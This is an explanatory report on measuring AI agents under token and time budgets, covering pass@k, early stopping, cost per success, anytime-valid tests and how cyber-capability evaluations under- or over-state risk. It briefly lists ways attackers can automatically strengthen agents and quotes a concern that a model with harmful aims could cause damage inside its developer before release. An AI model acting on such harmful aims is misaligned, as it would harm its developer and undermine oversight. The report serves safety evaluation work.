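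Some of the gain on HealthBench may come from scoring errors. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the grading model with two stronger ones, its scores differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores were too high about as often as too low, but a task counts as solved if any answer scores above the threshold, so ten runs provide many more chances for an upward error to make a task count as solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

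Extra attempts don't help when every success takes more tokens than the cap on each attempt allows. AISI's simulated network attack took at least 30M tokens in early tests, so ten runs of 10M tokens each, or even a hundred, would have produced no complete attacks.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

An evaluator could also try to save tokens by stopping only runs that seem likely to fail. Lin and colleagues stopped each agent as soon as they predicted it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

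Stopping weak runs early and using the saved tokens for new attempts has had mixed results. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) scored coding agents after 20,000 tokens and restarted those with below-median scores, with a shared cap of 75,000 tokens. In all four settings, restarting solved fewer tasks than letting every run continue. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), restarting flagged runs from scratch raised one model's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The paper's own restart method, which does not start from scratch, raised it to 71.8%.

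Early stopping also biases an evaluator's estimate of the success rate downwards, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The two-stage design can correct this. If a random tenth of the flagged runs continue to the cap, each can count for ten, and the evaluator still saves most of the tokens.

### When a time limit measures speed

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarks as Software* how a time limit can distort a comparison between harnesses. They tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the TerminalBench tasks. At the standard time limits, more than half of all failed runs had timed out. The share was 68% with the Claude Code harness and 18% with Gemini CLI.

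GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original. The gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly been faster, and the same model could solve most of the extra tasks with Terminus-2 when given higher limits.

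More runs at the standard limit would have measured the 20-point gap more precisely but would not have shown what caused it. Runs at the longer limits cost less than 32 times as much, because agents can stop when they finish, but Buchanan and colleagues could still afford them for only some of the agents.

### Cost per success

A low success rate may not stop someone who can afford many attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In one of its examples, a model solved a cryptography task in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so each success cost $224 on average. The success rate on a network intrusion task was higher, at 4.2%, but each run cost $40.18 and each success $965.

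*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity as the expected cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If attempts are independent and succeed with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Like pass@k, the measure assumes that someone can recognise a success. It is less relevant when a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting a network's owner.

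Estimates based on a few successes are very uncertain. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the exact interval for the success rate would be 0.04% to 8.9%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $43 to $9,000. When no run succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost, but the data can only set a lower limit. By the rule of three, that limit is about a third of the money spent, so after $10,000 without a success, the cost per success is at least about $3,300, with 95% confidence. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up on a task.

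The cost per success also depends on the cap. On difficult cyber tasks, AISI and Irregular found that it fell and then rose as the cap increased. It is high at very low caps because almost no run has time to succeed, and it rises again at very high caps because most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success only while the extra tokens produce more successes per token than the earlier ones did.

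To measure capability without using more tokens than necessary, AISI suggests looking for the cap with the fewest tokens per success. That cap can be too low to find out what a model can do. In the 100-run example, a cap of 10M tokens per run gives 30 successes for at most 1 billion tokens, or 33M each. Continuing all 50 unfinished runs to 100M would take another 4.5 billion tokens and add about 15 successes, at 300M each. The average would rise to 122M tokens per success, so an evaluator choosing between the two caps by this rule would pick 10M and miss the increase in the success rate from 30% to 45%.

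The average matters to an attacker who can try many targets and needs only a few successes, but someone targeting one particular system may be willing to pay for the late successes. AISI's most expensive run with a 50M-token cap cost less than $60, so 300M tokens would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most.

### Stopping when the results look good

Evaluators rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They add runs if early results seem promising, which can bias the estimate even when each run is scored correctly. Suppose an evaluator repeats a task until the first success, on run n, and reports a success rate of 1/n. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate averages 26%, because an early success ends the test before later failures can lower the rate.

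Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, at least one test will be significant about 14% of the time. With 20 batches, the figure is about 25%.

Raising the cap only for promising models adds another bias. A success curve cannot fall as the cap rises, so the extra tokens can raise those models' scores but never lower them, while the other models are still scored at the lower cap.

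*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group-sequential tests, which medical trials have long used. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to look at the results, and applies a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the 95% interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. The method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when successes are rare, and the paper does not correct for comparing many pairs of models.

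### Intervals that are valid at any time

Other methods let the evaluator stop at any moment and for any reason. Many of them work like a series of bets against a hypothesis. To test whether a success rate is at most 10%, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, triples it after each success and multiplies it by 7/9 after each failure. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

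0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

and if the rate is lower, so is the average. The stake therefore cannot be expected to grow while the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) presents as the basis of such methods, says that a stake like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who rejects the hypothesis when that happens has an error rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

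With 6 successes in 20 runs, the stake is 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴, or 21.6, which is just enough to reject a rate of 10% or less. A test planned for exactly 20 runs would give stronger evidence from the same data, since 6 or more successes would happen only 1.1% of the time at a rate of 10%. The evidence here is weaker because this test allows stopping at any time.

Testing every possible success rate in this way and keeping those not yet rejected gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). For 6 successes in 20 runs, a simple version that spreads its bets evenly over all success rates gives 7.5% to 62.7%, which is wider than the exact interval of 11.9% to 54.3% for a planned 20 runs.

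The bets remain valid if the evaluator raises the cap for new runs after seeing earlier results, as long as each run's cap is fixed before that run starts. A stake of 20 then shows that the success rate exceeds 10% at one or more of the caps used, but doesn't show which ones. It also shows nothing about caps that weren't used.

Results from repeated runs of the same task are related, so an evaluator can't treat each run as independent evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how models read financial charts, bets on the average of each independent group of results. An evaluator could similarly place one bet per task, on the average of its runs. The procedure is meant for paid evaluations that may end because the money runs out.

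Researchers have mostly used these methods to reduce the number of benchmark questions. *CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's score on a fixed set of questions. Hsu and Shekhar tried to shorten the test by using older models' results to choose the most informative questions, but choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, looked for the best five of 15 models on six benchmarks. When every model answered every question, their method needed 41% to 47% fewer questions on average than an earlier sequential method, RankCS. A second version sends each new question only to the models whose place is still in doubt. It needed 36% to 38% fewer answers than a version of RankCS that also drops models once their place is clear. Kuang and Xia assume every answer uses the same amount of the budget,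 so these reductions do not carry over directly to agents, where one run may use a hundred times as many tokens as another.

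## What do published evaluations claim about budgets they did not test?

When evaluators publish a score, they usually claim or imply something about larger budgets. These claims fall into four kinds, which need different assumptions.

| Claim | Meaning for larger budgets | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The model can do at least this much | The recorded successes are genuine |
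| Plateau | More spending would barely help | The curve does not rise again later, and the harness did not flatten it |
| Numerical forecast | The score would be about x at budget b | The fitted formula still holds at b |
| Missing capability | The model cannot do this | A model that could do it would have succeeded within the tested budget and number of attempts |

### Lower bounds

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first version of the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with up to 100M tokens each. It completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access.

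This lower bound needs no assumption about larger budgets, because extra tokens cannot undo the three successes. But it depends on how closely real networks resemble the simulated one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can succeed, but they leave its success rate uncertain, with an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65%.

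AISI added that the model's performance was still rising at 100M tokens and that it expected further gains beyond that, but it gave no number. This forecast is hard to check, even though it requires only that the curve keep rising for a while. McFadyen and colleagues later classified Mythos Preview's curve on the same attack as having flattened, but one more late step in a single run would have put it above their threshold. AISI got a better result on the attack in May, but it used a newer version of the model, so the result does not show what the first version would have done with more tokens.

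In July, AISI wrote that a score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops. A score from a flat curve is also a lower bound unless the evaluator can rule out a later rise. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protections must cover at least the demonstrated capabilities and should go further, but that nobody can be certain how much further.

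Developers also compare models with people who worked for a fixed time. According to METR, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report published with the model) sets pass marks for AI research tasks at the scores people reached after set times, such as 8 or 40 hours. A model that reaches the 40-hour mark can match that work, but falling short shows only that it did not match it on the budget it had, which may have been much smaller than the person's. At $150 an hour, 40 hours of work costs $6,000, while the most expensive run in AISI's 50M-token cyber tests cost less than $60.

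In July 2026, METR tried to measure models and people on the same scale. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training program from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

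From such data, METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the highest spending at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. METR estimates that a person would achieve a speedup of about 4% with $10,000. If an agent were still ahead of that after spending its full budget of $10,000, its expenditure horizon would be right-censored, and the evaluator could report only that it was at least $10,000. If the agent had fallen behind, its horizon would be below $10,000, unless more spending would let it catch up.

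### Claimed plateaus

In a passage that METR quotes, Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their models had "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". This is a stronger claim than a lower bound, because it implies that a larger limit would barely have changed the time horizons.

Their records of failed runs offer some support. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1 and sorted them by cause.

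| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

None of the named causes of failure is a lack of tokens, although a run that kept repeating a failed action may have continued until the limit. Half of o1's failures came from giving up, which a higher limit would not prevent. Even a real plateau is no evidence about later models.

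METR pointed out in July 2026 that a plateau score is not well defined if the curve never levels off. In March, AISI noted that METR's results suggested that gains at high token budgets might not extend to all software tasks. But by July, AISI had found that scores on TerminalBench kept improving even at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. The two organisations used different tasks and models, so the later finding does not refute the 2025 claim, but it makes it unsafe to assume a plateau for newer models.

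Some writers claim that whole groups of models plateau. Ruiloba Portilla finds a plateau in every release period studied, and estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute must use about 25 times as much compute running it to reach the same performance. The post therefore concludes that running models for longer does not completely undermine laws based on training compute. That conclusion depends on individual models plateauing, which the post's pooled curves cannot establish.

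### Numerical forecasts

AISI and Irregular give the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2M tokens that might reach 30% at 50M, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment (AISI, March 2026). They also report that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points in AISI's tests.

If the example follows that pattern, each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points, and the success rate at 10M tokens is 17.5%. An evaluator who stopped there would report little more than half of the 50M figure. But "might" could mean that 30% is the most likely result or the highest plausible one. The evaluator would have to state the formula, an interval and how well the method had predicted results at budgets left out of the fit for others to be able to check the forecast.

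Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to forecast that models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the forecast could be wrong if the trend changes or if their tasks differ from real work. The forecast also depends on the token limits of future evaluations, because the measured trend changes with the limit.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

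The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. In May, AISI reported that the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Even those two results would be weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the first version had also made ten attempts and failed every time, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% limit). If the two versions were equally good, all three successes would come from the newer one about 10% of the time.

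In the same evaluation, AISI makes the broader claim that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. It gives the budget for the newer models on these tasks, an average of five runs of up to 50M tokens, but not for the older models. The date therefore marks the first recorded success under AISI's testing conditions, and an earlier model might have succeeded with more tokens or attempts.

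Developers report results for different numbers of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) surveyed how developers tried to get the best performance out of their models in dangerous-capability tests. One developer reported pass@12 on cyber tasks, often pass@1 on self-improvement tasks, and the most common of 32 answers on multiple-choice questions about biological risks. For several other developers, the survey found no such tests.

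These measures support different claims. If all 12 attempts at a cyber task fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 22%, and at that rate an attacker who could recognise a success would soon get one by retrying. If a self-improvement task has only one attempt and it fails, the rate could be as high as 95%. The most common of 32 answers shows what a user who cannot check answers would get. If that answer is wrong, the model may still sometimes produce the right one.

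### Proposals for reporting

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argues in his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes publishing curves of performance against compute and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

The choice of horizontal axis can also affect which system looks better. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, recommend plotting scores against compute or time. According to the slides, a single chain of reasoning has to proceed step by step, so time eventually becomes a bottleneck. Several agents working in parallel can finish sooner but use compute less efficiently. A group of agents might therefore look better than a single agent when scores are plotted against hours, but worse when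 they are plotted against tokens.

According to METR, OpenAI published a curve showing the probability that its model solves the Erdős unit-distance problem, a famous question in geometry, at different levels of compute. METR also lists ways to summarise a curve that hasn't levelled off, such as the gain from each tenfold increase in spending. It warns that a fixed budget for every task differs from an average budget that the agent can distribute among tasks, so evaluators who publish a curve should state which one they used.

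AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports both the share of tasks solved and how reliably the model solves them. It also plans to use "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving new tasks. These would reduce the need for forecasts but could be very large. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild programs from scratch. One model used up to 1 billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

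Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* starts from the attacker's budget instead of the evaluator's. A model that seems safe in a limited test can become unsafe when attackers generate many versions of a prompt or use other models to improve their attacks, as long as the result is worth the cost.

Projection is hard to avoid because direct testing can cost far more than the attack itself. Suppose each run costs $10 and an attacker has $100,000, enough for 10,000 independent attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator would need about 584,000 runs without a success. Those runs would cost $5.8 million, nearly 60 times the attacker's budget. With less money, the evaluator needs either a model of how success varies or evidence about the separate steps of the attack.

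Attackers can also change the agent. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* lists five ways to improve one automatically:

- running a task many times;
- allowing more steps per run;
- rewriting prompts after failures;
- training the model on its own successful runs;
- changing how the agent plans and uses tools.

Pass@k and success curves cover more attempts and longer runs. The other three produce a different agent with its own success curve, and they need not be expensive. The researchers spent less than $36, for eight hours of computing on one advanced AI chip, to improve an agent on a set of cyber tasks. A forecast of what attackers could achieve with $100,000 would therefore be too low if it covered only extra attempts by the original agent.

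### Comparability, cost and time

AISI says its low cap keeps results comparable and horizons measurable. Those are good reasons to publish a score at a standard budget, but they do not justify leaving out scores at other budgets, because an evaluator can publish the whole curve of score against budget and mark the standard score on it.

Relying on the standard score alone can delay the discovery of a dangerous capability. Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* simulates how long evaluators with limited resources would take to notice that models had crossed a threshold. In AISI's results, one model's horizon was six times as long at 50M tokens as at 2.5M. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an evaluator using the lower cap would see a given horizon about a year after models first reached it at the higher cap.

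Testing larger budgets is relatively affordable, at least for short cyber tasks. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. If the price per token stayed the same, raising the cap from 50M to 1 billion tokens would multiply this by at most 20, to $71,000. Open-ended research tasks cost more to test. METR's six NanoGPT runs could have used $60,000 on a single task.

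Extra testing time is harder to get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If a shared connection allowed 1M tokens a minute, 355 runs of 50M tokens would take about 12 days.

A larger allowance would shorten the total testing time, because runs can proceed in parallel, but it would not shorten a single long run by much. The Stanford CS224R slides describe agent systems that work for days or weeks. A tester with three days cannot observe a two-week run, however much it spends, and has to forecast the result, wait until after the release or get access earlier. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training because a capable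 model with harmful aims could do damage inside the company training it before any release.

Forecasts are the weakest part of these proposals. AISI says it is developing ways to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, but it lists whether this is possible as an open question. Extrapolating from 2.5M to 50M tokens spans a 20-fold increase, far beyond the range over which researchers have checked fitted curves against longer runs.

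### What frameworks and rules require

Developers' safety frameworks set out which capabilities require stronger protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, called for testers to use enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. It also called for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

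Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to adjust the compute, tools and prompts used in tests so that they are less likely to underestimate a model. Their elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do, and their evaluation teams should have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model.

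The code does not set a minimum number of tokens or a size for the margin. In AISI's cyber tests, the margin would have had to multiply the 2.5M-token horizon by six or seven to cover results at 50M tokens. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, a margin based on older models would probably have been too small.
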